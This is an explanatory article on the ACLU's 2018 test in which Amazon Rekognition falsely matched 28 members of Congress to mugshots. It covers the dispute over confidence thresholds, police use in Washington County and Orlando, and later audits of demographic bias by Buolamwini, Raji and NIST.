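# The ACLU's 2018 test of Amazon Rekognition on members of Congress

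## Face matching, and how Amazon sold it to police

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. Rekognition matched 28 members to people who had been arrested, and all 28 matches were wrong, as Snow reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018).

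Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, launched Rekognition at the end of 2016. Customers send images over the internet and pay a small fee for each one, so they don't need special hardware or any knowledge of machine learning. The service labels objects and scenes. It also offers face analysis, which estimates attributes such as whether a person looks happy, and face recognition, which compares a face with other faces to find out whose it is. Police bought the service for face recognition. In its launch post, *Amazon Rekognition*, AWS suggested checking an employee's face against a badge photo, building billboards that collect demographic data about viewers, and "visual surveillance" for people of interest, but did not mention police.

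### How a face search works

A customer first builds a database, which Amazon calls a collection. For each photograph the customer submits, Rekognition finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers, a "face vector". It keeps the vector and discards the image. Engineers train such systems to produce more similar vectors for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people.

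To search, the customer submits a new photograph. Rekognition turns the face in it into a vector too, compares that with every vector in the collection, and gives each stored face a similarity score from 0 to 100. It then returns the faces that score above a threshold, highest first, up to a maximum number of results. The customer can set both limits.

The similarity score measures how alike two vectors are. Amazon and the press often call it "confidence", which can mislead readers into thinking that a score of 95 means the match has a 95% chance of being right. That chance also depends on things the score doesn't measure, above all whether the person in the new photograph is in the database. If the person is not there, every match is false, even one that scores 99.

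Police trainers in Washington County, Oregon, knew that the software could return the wrong person. Their slides include a correct match with a score of 96.03 and a wrong one with a score of 94.66. The county released the slides in response to the ACLU of Oregon's *Public records request related to the Amazon Rekognition facial recognition service* (2018). The slides also use a picture of O. J. Simpson, who had never been in the county's jail. The search still returned a candidate, a white man with a beard, according to *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a 2019 Washington Post investigation that ran in the Daily Herald.

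Raising the threshold removes false matches, in which the system pairs two different people. It also creates missed matches, in which the system fails to pair two photographs of the same person. Take an invented case. A deputy searches with photographs of Ann, Ben and Carl. Ann and Ben have mugshots in the database and Carl does not. Four pairs get high scores:

| New photograph | Face in database | Score | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 95 |
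|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 97 | correct match | correct match | correct match |
| Carl | a stranger | 91 | false match | false match | not returned |
| Ben (blurred) | Ben | 88 | correct match | missed match | missed match |
| Ann | a stranger | 82 | false match | not returned | not returned |

With the threshold at 80, the deputy finds both Ann and Ben, but also two innocent strangers. Raising it to 95 removes the strangers but also loses Ben. No threshold gets everything right here, because Carl resembles a stranger more closely than Ben's blurred photograph resembles Ben's mugshot. A police force looking for leads has some reason to set the threshold low, since a missed match may mean a lost suspect, while a false match mostly harms somebody else.

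Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose that photos of two different people score above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. Searches of 25,000 mugshots, the number in the ACLU's test, would then produce an average of one false match every four searches. With the same software and threshold, searches of 300,000 mugshots would produce an average of three false matches per search.

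### Washington County's mugshots

The Washington County Sheriff's Office, outside Portland, was the first US police agency known to use Rekognition. Its deputies had been identifying suspects by emailing pictures to colleagues and waiting for someone to recognise the face, which usually took two or three days. Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst at the office, was looking for something faster when Amazon announced the service.

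*Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017), a guest post on Amazon's blog, described the set-up. The jail had mugshots going back to 2001. Adzima uploaded about 300,000 of them, front views only, and Rekognition took roughly three days to index them. By 1 February 2017 Adzima had told Amazon that the collection was in place. Deputies could search it from a web page and later from a phone app. Loading the photographs cost about $400, and running the system cost about $6 a month.

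Before release, a detective gave Adzima's team 20 photographs of people whose names the detective knew but the team did not. The team ran each photograph through the software, chose the most similar face from the results, and got 75% right. This test measured the software and its users together, on a very small sample. Adzima does not say how often the five failures involved naming the wrong person rather than nobody, which is an important difference.

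People had to review the matches, because the face with the highest score was often not the right one, Adzima said in June 2017, according to Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government. In one early case, a man scanned goods at a hardware store's self-checkout and left without paying. A search using the camera's picture of him returned four mugshots with scores above 80. One of the four looked familiar to the staff, and a detective then found that man on Facebook, wearing what appeared to be the same hoodie. Unless the man had several mugshots on file, at least three of the four results were false matches, but the search still gave the deputies the lead they wanted.

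The usual figure for how often deputies searched is uncertain. In November 2017 the system's developer told a police department in Arizona that they used the tool "roughly 20 times a day", or about 7,300 searches a year. But deputies told the Post's reporters that the office had logged a little over 1,000 searches in all of 2018, or about three a day. The county's Amazon bill for December 2017 lists 2,701 images processed in the server region that held the original collection. Amazon charges for indexing new mugshots as well as for searches, and the jail books well over a thousand people a month, so the bill doesn't show how many of those images were searches. The logged count seems more reliable, though deputies may not have logged every search.

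### Orlando's cameras

While Washington County's deputies began with a picture from a particular case, the city of Orlando, Florida, tried a more ambitious use of Rekognition. It wanted to connect the software to its live cameras and check passing faces against a list of people of interest. Every passer-by in such a system is in effect a new search, so the chances of a false match grow with the number of people who pass.

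Amazon made the trial cheap. In late 2017 it released a video version of the service, which AWS introduced in *Welcoming Amazon Rekognition Video* (2017), and an Amazon product manager thanked city staff for getting a quote approved in time for the launch event. On 19 December 2017, both sides signed a contract for 15 days of a senior consultant's time at $2,600 a day. Amazon then cancelled the $39,000 charge as a "one time adoption incentive".

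Accounts differ on how far the pilot went. Amazon described the system as searching for people of interest through "cameras all over the city". According to Best Practice AI's short case summary, *Orlando Police Department cross-references faces against persons of interest*, the system flagged only volunteers from the police department. Both accounts could be true if the cameras were live and the system searched only for officers' faces. The pilot ended in July 2019, according to the Wikipedia article *Amazon Rekognition*.

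### What the ACLU published in May 2018

Amazon named both customers on its website, and Adzima had spoken at Amazon's conferences and appeared on local television. ACLU branches in California, Oregon and Florida noticed the names and filed public records requests. They released the results on 22 May 2018, after a six-month investigation, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. The emails they obtained revealed that Amazon had put a lot of effort into winning police customers and that the agencies had done little to set rules.

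Amazon made the first contact with the county in January 2017, when an account manager noticed that somebody there was using the new service and wrote to offer support. Within ten days a Rekognition manager asked to use the county as an example inside the company, because it "could help us build interest for law enforcement customers". Amazon staff edited Adzima's blog post, had him remove the photographs of suspects, and arranged for him to speak at a conference in Washington. They asked for sample surveillance images to guide the product's training, and asked whether they should consider dashboard and body cameras too. They also put the county in touch with a maker of police body cameras, whose vice president wanted to know how the county had overcome "stakeholder resistance". The county's developer agreed to talk, but pointed out that Oregon law forbade face recognition on body cameras.

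In *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the ACLU quoted marketing material in which Amazon called law enforcement a "common use case" and "person tracking" an "easy and accurate" way to monitor people. Amazon advertised that Rekognition could pick out up to 100 faces in one image and search databases of tens of millions of faces. It also recommended the service for body-camera footage, but deleted that passage after the ACLU complained.

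In February 2017 the sheriff's executive staff hesitated to endorse Amazon publicly, because people might get "a Big Brother vibe" and the ACLU might object. They asked for "more happy examples" first. That month a manager in the county's central technology department learned of the project from a chance conversation with the sheriff's developers at a Starbucks, and colleagues asked who had reviewed the security of moving the mugshots to an outside server. On 12 February 2018 the sheriff's office told the ACLU that it had no policy on face recognition. It answered "Not applicable" to a request for records of any public process before the purchase, and said it would withhold emails covered by its nondisclosure agreement with Amazon.

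The office adopted a policy in late April, before the disclosure but more than a year after the searches began, as Shepherd reported in *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff*. The policy requires a link to a crime, with some exceptions, and bans mass surveillance. The sheriff's spokesman, Jeff Talbot, said the office searched only mugshots it already held and had told the public about the tool through local television. Talbot also said staff confirmed every match by another method, according to POLICE Magazine's *ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement* (2018).

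The county's best defence is that a deputy who treats a match as a tip, and checks it, will discard many false ones. Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, doubted that the check would be independent. He told the Post that once the computer has supplied a name, investigators ask "where's the evidence to support the computer's analysis?" instead of who committed the crime. Deputies and public defenders said in 2019 that nobody had yet challenged an arrest in the county over a mistaken match. But deputies did not have to mention a face search in their arrest reports, so a defendant might never learn about the match.

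Amazon defended the product and went on selling it. In an Associated Press story that CBS News ran as *Amazon Investors Wary Of Company Selling Facial-Recognition Tech To Cops*, an Amazon spokesman described Rekognition as an object detection tool that could help with law enforcement tasks. AWS wrote on its machine learning blog that customers used the service to prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families, and that the company remained "excited" about public-sector uses, including police work.

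### The letters of June 2018

On the day it released the emails, the ACLU had published a letter to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, co-signed by 35 other organisations. It had also started a petition. By 18 June, when campaigners took both to Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, the letter had nearly 70 signers and the petition more than 150,000, according to the ACLU's *Over 150,000 People Tell Amazon* (2018). Human Rights Watch and the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee were among the groups that signed the letter. Both the letter and the petition demanded that Amazon stop providing face recognition to governments, which went well beyond asking for a more accurate product or rules on its use. The groups mainly feared that police would track protesters and immigrants, and a system that made no mistakes would make that easier.

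The campaigners delivered a third document that day, a letter signed by 19 Amazon shareholders (White, 2018, *Amazon shareholders demand company stop selling facial recognition technology to governments*). The shareholders also asked Bezos to stop selling and marketing the technology to governments. In the *Letter from shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published, they warned that the product could hurt the share price and complained that they had seen no evidence of board oversight. They also feared that governments would use it disproportionately against people of colour, immigrants and civil society organisations, and that Amazon might sell it abroad, according to CADE's *Amazon shareholders concerned about facial recognition technology* (2018). The dispute reached a shareholder vote in 2019.

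Amazon employees wrote to Bezos the same month. In their letter, which Privacy SOS reproduced, they cited the coalition and the petition and called Rekognition "another powerful tool for the surveillance state". They also discussed another Amazon customer, Palantir, a data analysis company that ran its software on AWS. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on Palantir for detentions and deportations. US authorities were then separating migrant children from their parents at the border, and the employees connected the separations to Palantir's work for ICE. By the ACLU's count, hundreds of employees joined the demand that Amazon stop supplying face recognition to governments.

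None of the four appeals was based on a measurement of how often Rekognition was wrong when it searched mugshots. Anyone with an AWS account could still use the service, and the ACLU of Northern California opened an account.

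## The test on Congress and the dispute over the threshold

The ACLU of Northern California built a tool much like Washington County's. Its staff loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into a Rekognition collection and searched it with public photographs of every sitting senator and representative. They kept Amazon's default settings, including a threshold of 80. The test cost $12.33.

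Congress has 535 voting seats, so the test involved about 535 searches. The ACLU counted every match as an error, which assumes that the collection held no member's own mugshot. Rekognition returned no match for 507 members and matched the other 28, three senators and 25 representatives, to strangers' mugshots. Fifteen of the 28 were Democrats and 13 were Republicans. Six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including John Lewis of Georgia, a leader of the civil rights movement.

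### Two ways to count the errors

The 28 members are 5.2% of Congress, and *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (Singer, 2018) reported an error rate of 5% in the New York Times. But Rekognition compared each member with 25,000 mugshots, making about 13.4 million comparisons in all. If each of the 28 matched a single mugshot, the software wrongly matched two faces about once in every 480,000 comparisons.

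Both figures are correct. The rate per comparison measures how often the software errs, and the rate per search measures the risk to a person whose photograph the police run. Washington County's collection was 12 times as large as the ACLU's. With the same threshold and the same rate per comparison, the county would have had about six false matches for every ten searches, or about 600 in 2018, when deputies logged about 1,000 searches. This estimate is rough because members of Congress sit for well-lit portraits, while deputies often search with stills from shop cameras, and the ACLU's test does not show how much that difference changes the rate.

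### Members of colour

Snow reported that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. Snow did not give the count behind the 40% figure, though 11 of the 28 matches would be 39%. The ACLU's published list of names seems to include 12 members of colour, which would be 43%: six Black members (Bishop, Butterfield, Clay, Lewis, Rush and Veasey) and six Latino members (Espaillat, Gallego, Gomez, Grijalva, Gutiérrez and Torres).

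The 20% figure holds up. Adding together the Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Native American members in the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 115th Congress* (2018), and leaving out those without a full vote, gives 111 people at most, since some may belong to two groups. The choice between 11 and 12 makes little difference to the rates:

| Basis | Members of colour falsely matched | Other members falsely matched |
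|---|---|---|
| ACLU's percentages | 11 of 107 (10.3%) | 17 of 428 (4.0%) |
| Published list and Congressional Research Service counts | 12 of 111 (10.8%) | 16 of 424 (3.8%) |

Some of the press misreported the 39% figure. The technology site Gizmodo wrote that it was the error rate for members of colour, when it was their share of the errors. A 39% error rate would have meant about 42 false matches among members of colour alone, more than the test produced in total.

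If the 28 errors had fallen on members at random, 11 or more would have fallen on members of colour only about one time in 80. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is much less certain. On the ACLU's figures, the error rate for members of colour was 2.6 times the rate for everyone else. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.2 to more than 5.

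The cause of the gap is harder to establish, because the ACLU did not publish the racial make-up of the 25,000 mugshots. Face recognition software mostly confuses people who look alike, which often means people of the same sex and race. A Black congressman is therefore more likely than a white congressman to be falsely matched in a collection full of Black men, even if the software works equally well for both. Suppose, to simplify, that Rekognition never confused white people with people of colour, and was equally likely to confuse any two people within either group. A collection in which 72% of the faces were people of colour would then produce the whole gap. If the collection was evenly split, the gap would instead come entirely from the software. If it was mostly white, the software's real disparity would be larger than the test suggested.

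The results for women suggest that the make-up of the collection did matter. Women held about a fifth of the seats in Congress, and Snow cited research showing that face recognition is less accurate for women, so one would expect at least five or six women among the 28. The list has one, Norma Torres of California. The most likely reason is that most people in arrest photographs are men.

Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, objected that the ACLU's mugshot collection was skewed. Gizmodo replied that real mugshot databases are skewed too, because American police arrest darker-skinned people disproportionately. That is a good reply, but it supports only part of what the ACLU said. The test is weak evidence that the software itself is less accurate for darker faces. If the ACLU's collection resembled a real database, the test is better evidence that police who search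 arrest photographs will get more false matches for people of colour, whatever the reason.

### Amazon's answer

Amazon responded on the day of publication, 26 July, with a statement that Inverse printed in full in *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*. Amazon mainly objected that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. It said that a setting of 80 was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that it guided police to use at least 95. Amazon also repeated a common misreading of similarity scores by defining the confidence score as "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match".

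A day later, Wood (2018) gave a higher number, writing in *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* that "we continue to recommend" a threshold of no less than 99 for law enforcement. According to GeekWire, Wood argued that people should not "throw away the oven because the temperature could be set wrong". Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reported that Wood also thought it reasonable for the government to decide which threshold the police must use.

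The ACLU (2018) pointed out that Amazon had moved from a threshold of 80 to 95 and then to 99 within 48 hours. It also had evidence that Amazon used 80 for faces as well as for objects such as hot dogs. At the time, Amazon's website showed a threshold of 80 for "Face-Based User Verification", and Rekognition applied the default without requiring customers to say how they would use the service, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Singer found the same number in an Amazon example about checking an employee's face against a work badge.

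A threshold that gives a false match in one of every 19 searches of 25,000 mugshots would hardly ever give one in a badge check, which compares a face with a single photograph. But 80 was also the default for searches of whole collections, and it still is, according to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the company's current instructions for programmers. To follow Amazon's advice, a police force would have had to find it and change the setting itself.

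Wood also complained that the ACLU had not disclosed its method or its data. The ACLU had briefly described the method but had not released the photographs, so nobody could repeat the test exactly. It said it had verified the results with an independent expert, whom the ACLU of Northern California did not name in its press release.

### What a higher threshold removes, and what it loses

Amazon ran its own version of the test with the threshold set at 99. It compared members of Congress with 850,000 faces from a dataset used in academic research, 34 times as many as the ACLU had used. GeekWire reported that Amazon found no misidentifications. The test involved about 455 million comparisons, so the result strongly supports Amazon's claim that the threshold matters. It does not show how many false matches the ACLU's photographs would have produced at a threshold of 99, because Amazon also changed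 the collection.

In 2020, the technology research company Comparitech repeated the test more closely in *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*. It compared photographs of 430 representatives and 100 senators with four different sets of 25,000 arrest photographs and averaged the results. The arrest photographs came from the website Jailbase.com, according to Tech Monitor. Rekognition falsely matched an average of 32 members of Congress at a threshold of 80 and none at 95 or above.

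So the ACLU's count was not due to chance, and Amazon was right that a higher threshold would have removed the errors. Comparitech suggested that the software had got slightly worse since 2018, but the difference between 28 and 32 false matches is small enough to come from chance or a different batch of mugshots.

Comparitech also got the false match rate for US politicians wrong. It reported 13%, but 32 of 530 is 6%. Its figure of 5% for British politicians (73 of 1,429) was correct. Comparitech wondered whether the two groups looked substantially different to the software, but the correct rates barely differ.

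Neither Amazon's experiment nor Comparitech's measured missed matches. Software that never returned a match would also score zero false matches, so a result of zero means little without a count of the correct matches that remain. To get that count, the testers would have had to add different photographs of the same politicians to the collection and see how many Rekognition found. Comparitech acknowledged this gap, while Amazon reported only that there were no false matches.

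Washington County's cases suggest that a higher threshold could lose correct matches. The correct match in its training slides scored 96.03, which would pass a threshold of 95 but not one of 99. Adzima described three successful searches in 2017: the hardware store thief, with scores above 80; a man using a stolen credit card, filmed from a high angle at low resolution, with a match above 95; and a man on Facebook, with a match close to 100. A threshold of 99 might have kept only the last. Three chosen successes cannot show how often this would happen, but they show why an investigator with a poor image might want a lower threshold.

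In 2024, Amazon published rates for both kinds of error in *Rekognition face matching*, AWS's description of the product and its limits. The rates came from an outside laboratory's test at a threshold of 95, which divided people into six groups by skin tone and gender. Even in the worst-performing groups, Rekognition missed about 3 in 10,000 true matches and made about one false match per 830,000 comparisons of different people. The photographs were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, so these rates are a poor guide to how Rekognition performs on a blurred still from a shop camera.

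### The thresholds deputies used

Amazon's defence was about how police should use Rekognition, but its best-known police customer used it differently. Adzima's June 2017 guest post on Amazon's blog contains code for two search tools. The phone app's code sets the threshold at 0.85, which the ACLU read as 85. Adzima probably meant that, but Amazon's scale runs from 0 to 100, so a setting of 0.85 would exclude almost nothing. The web tool's code sets no threshold, so it would have used Amazon's default. Route Fifty described the county's matches that month as "no less than 80 percent" accurate, which suggests that the default was already 80. If so, Amazon had published instructions for searching mugshots at the same setting it later criticised the ACLU for using.

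The county then lowered its threshold, and by November 2017 its tool returned up to five faces that scored above 50, according to GCN (2017). In 2019 the sheriff's office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The Washington Post investigation in the Daily Herald found that deputies received five candidates for every search and did not see the scores. Adzima had removed the percentages, and had made the tool always return five faces because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had done something wrong.

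Under those settings, searching for each of the 535 members of Congress would have returned 2,675 wrong candidates. The ACLU's threshold was much stricter than the one deputies had.

The sheriff's office replied that it had never regarded the results as matches, only as leads, and that its policy forbade investigators to take enforcement action on a lead alone. Amazon accepted this explanation, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who used a threshold below 99% were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. Another spokesperson defended the county on Twitter for being "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", according to *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Amazon then issued guidelines in which it again told police to use a 99% threshold for identification.

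Amazon's two defences are hard to reconcile. If Rekognition only narrows the field for a human investigator, a low threshold is sensible. But then the ACLU's 80% threshold was not "far too low", as Wood had called it, and the 28 false matches are a fair sample of what an investigator would have to sort through. If police need a 99% threshold to be safe, Amazon should have objected to the county's settings. The company's documentation did allow lower thresholds where a larger set of candidates helps, such as in searches for missing persons. But a source familiar with the county's system told Gizmodo that deputies used it in cases from theft to homicide.

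### What a deputy's review can catch

Amazon's strongest point was that a person reviews the results before anyone acts on them. The ACLU counted the faces the software returned without such a review, so nobody knows how many of the 28 a careful officer would have rejected. Wood also cited research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that human experts working with an algorithm made the most accurate judgements.

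A person can easily see some errors. For example, no deputy would mistake O. J. Simpson for the bearded white man in the county's slides. An officer can also use evidence that the software lacks, such as a tattoo, an alibi or, in the hardware store case, a hoodie in a Facebook picture.

Lookalikes are much harder to tell apart. Rekognition picks the most similar faces out of 300,000, so the false candidates that reach a deputy include the ones people are also most likely to confuse with the suspect. Washington County's deputies were not experts like those in the standards agency's research. Their training consisted of an emailed copy of the policy and a short slide presentation, and Amazon gave the investigators no direct training.

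Hiding the scores made the review even harder, because a deputy looking at five faces could not tell whether the best match had scored 99 or 55. Amazon told the Post that police could run artists' sketches through Rekognition, but that it expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches produced this way". Deputies in Washington County could also run sketches, but they could not see the confidence scores.

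Adzima designed the tool to always return five faces, which also hides the possibility that the suspect is not in the database. POGO compared this kind of search with an eyewitness line-up, where good practice is to warn witnesses that the culprit may not be there, so that they do not feel obliged to choose the closest face. An empty result from Rekognition would serve as a similar warning to a deputy.

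Review also takes time that an officer on the street may not have, though a detective working on an old theft usually does. Snow worried that an officer about to approach someone might get a false match to a person with a weapons arrest. For comparison, Snow described a San Francisco case in which an automatic number plate reader wrongly flagged a car as stolen. The police stopped the car, handcuffed the driver, an elderly Black woman, and made her kneel at gunpoint.

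## The 2019 audit of Rekognition and the test on California legislators

The ACLU's test on Congress could not show whether Rekognition itself made more mistakes with darker faces, because the result also depended on whose mugshots were in the collection. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already avoided that problem by testing face analysis, in which software examines one photograph at a time without a collection. But police identify suspects with face recognition, so an audit of face analysis is only indirectly relevant to their work.

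### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often commercial software got a person's gender wrong when labelling a portrait male or female. The study did not test face recognition or include Amazon's software.

Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, built a new set of photographs because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard test set and 86% of another. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The study counted types I (the palest) to III as lighter and types IV to VI (the darkest) as darker. It also divided people by gender,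 which gave four groups, each with between 21% and 30% of the portraits.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee that the error rate reached 47% for some women with the darkest skin, where random guessing would give 50%.

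Poor photographs could have caused some of these errors, since the African portraits were generally less sharp than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because they were good and the members had the widest range of skin types. Error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's software made no mistakes about anyone else. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause. The researchers suggested that it might correlate with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

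### Adding Amazon

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the same portraits in August 2018, a month after the ACLU published its results. They wanted to know whether publicly naming companies had made them improve. They retested the three named companies and added Amazon, because it was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition company, because it had responded publicly to the first study. They left out any portrait in which the software found no face.

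The table shows the percentage of each group whose gender the software got wrong:

| Company | Year of test | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2017 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 2017 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 2017 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Microsoft | 2018 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 2018 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
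| IBM | 2018 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | 2018 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | 2018 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |

Amazon had the highest overall error rate of the five companies in 2018, at 8.7%. Rekognition made about 110 errors, about 85 of them on darker-skinned women, who made up a fifth of the portraits.

All three companies in the first study released new versions within seven months of that audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's rates were similar to the other companies' rates in 2017. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos that year, so the comparison is weak evidence that publicity caused the improvement. But Microsoft's and Megvii's results show that a company could get its error rate for darker-skinned women below 5% by the summer of 2018.

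### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood of AWS replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* in January 2019, the day after the New York Times reported the results. He mainly objected that the audit had tested face analysis and drawn conclusions about face recognition. He wrote that the two features relied on completely different technology and that Amazon had trained them on different data. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, similarly criticised the Times for discussing the gender results alongside Amazon's sales to police.

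Wood was right that one cannot infer anything precise about false matches from a 31% error rate for gender. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) examined the connection in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, using about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of 26,000 people. They ran gender software on each photograph, then used two face recognition programs, one open-source and one unnamed commercial product, to compare the photographs. When the gender software was wrong about one person in a pair of different people, the pair tended to get a lower similarity score, so a false match was less likely. Pairs in which it was wrong about both people scored higher, but such pairs were rare. People whose gender was labeled correctly in some photographs and incorrectly in others had more missed matches.

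A gender error is therefore a poor predictor of a false match. But the study compared photographs within each demographic group, so one group could still have more errors of both kinds.

Buolamwini replied to Wood in a post arguing that companies should check any system that analyses faces for bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. If they do, gender errors are a problem in their own right, because at the error rate in the audit, a search restricted to faces that Rekognition labelled female would have left out nearly a third of the darker-skinned women. The disagreement was also partly about terminology. In the congressional testimony, Buolamwini treated face recognition as one kind of facial analysis, while Amazon used the two terms for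 separate features.

Wood also complained that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. This was a fair warning about applying the results to the current product, but it did not make them wrong for the version Amazon had been selling in August. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version.

Later tests support Amazon's claim to have improved Rekognition, though a much smaller gap between groups remained. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested it again in October 2019 and found that it got gender right 99.75% of the time, with a gap of half a percentage point between groups, but its age estimates were still much better for some groups than for others. Qiu and colleagues also tested Amazon's software on the parliamentary portraits and found that its error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to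 3.3%, but warned that the companies might by then have trained their software on them. On the mugshot-style photographs, Amazon's software was wrong about 7.1% of the pictures of Black women and 0.5% of those of white men.

Wood complained that the paper did not state which confidence threshold the researchers had used. Rekognition gives each gender label a confidence score, and a customer can ignore labels with low scores. The audit accepted the label each system returned, whatever its score. A threshold can make a large difference. When IBM counted only answers with scores above 99%, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against 17% in the audit. The paper would have been more useful if it had shown Amazon's results at several thresholds.

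But a cut-off lowers the error rate by leaving some people without an answer, and it may leave out more people from one group than from another. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A 99% cut-off would have discarded more of those women's portraits than of lighter-skinned people's, and a low error rate on the remaining portraits would not show this. Wood's post also recommended 99% for police who match faces, which is a different task from labelling gender.

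Buolamwini answered that a system can be confident and wrong, and that users often keep the default settings. Wood relied on Amazon's documentation to guide customers, but Biometric Update reported that an analyst in Clackamas County, Oregon, had called it "very lacking or wrong" in correspondence that the ACLU obtained.

Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own test of the new version, which ran gender classification on more than 12,000 photographs (1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups) and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Wood gave no error rates and did not say whether Amazon had compared Black women separately with everyone else. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about the photographs for anyone to assess the result.

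The test was large enough that Amazon could hardly have missed a difference like the one Qiu and colleagues later found. At the rates they reported, 1,000 photographs of Black women would have produced about 71 errors and 1,000 of white women about 21. Amazon may have used easier photographs or discarded answers with low scores, but nobody can tell without the details.

AWS also reported a search of one million faces with photographs from parliamentary websites, which produced no false matches at a threshold of 99. This was the right kind of test for a dispute about face recognition, but as with Amazon's earlier test on Congress, AWS did not report how many matches the search missed. Wood also did not break down the results by group.

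### The researchers' open letter

In spring 2019, artificial intelligence researchers defended the audit in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* reported 26 signers, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported around 45, probably because more people signed after the letter appeared. Gebru, who by then worked at Google, also signed.

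The signers rejected Wood's claim that face analysis and face recognition use completely different technology. They wrote that many researchers regard the two as closely related and that engineers can use face recognition datasets to train face analysis models. They concluded that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. Bias in face analysis is a reasonable ground for testing face recognition, but it can't replace that test.

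Amazon had also said that it could not reproduce the audit's results. The signers answered that IBM and Microsoft had reproduced the original study's data and used it to improve their products, Bloomberg reported. The signers also had reasons beyond the gender results for demanding a halt to police sales. They pointed out that no law required Amazon's customers to protect civil liberties, and they worried about "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a computer's answer more than they should. Michael Punke, an Amazon vice president for public policy, had said that the company supported legislation, but the signers wanted sales to stop until it was in place.

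Washington County defended its use of the software. By April 2019 it had roughly 350,000 mugshots, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Adzima argued that bias was not a concern because a human made the final decision, though the deputies making that decision could not see the similarity scores.

### The government's measurement of false matches

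In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a large study of false matches by demographic group, which the dispute had lacked. NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from US government collections, including mugshots, visa applications and border crossings.

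When the algorithms compared one face with another, they falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. Women generally had more false matches than men, and African American women often had the highest rates. Missed matches varied much less between groups.

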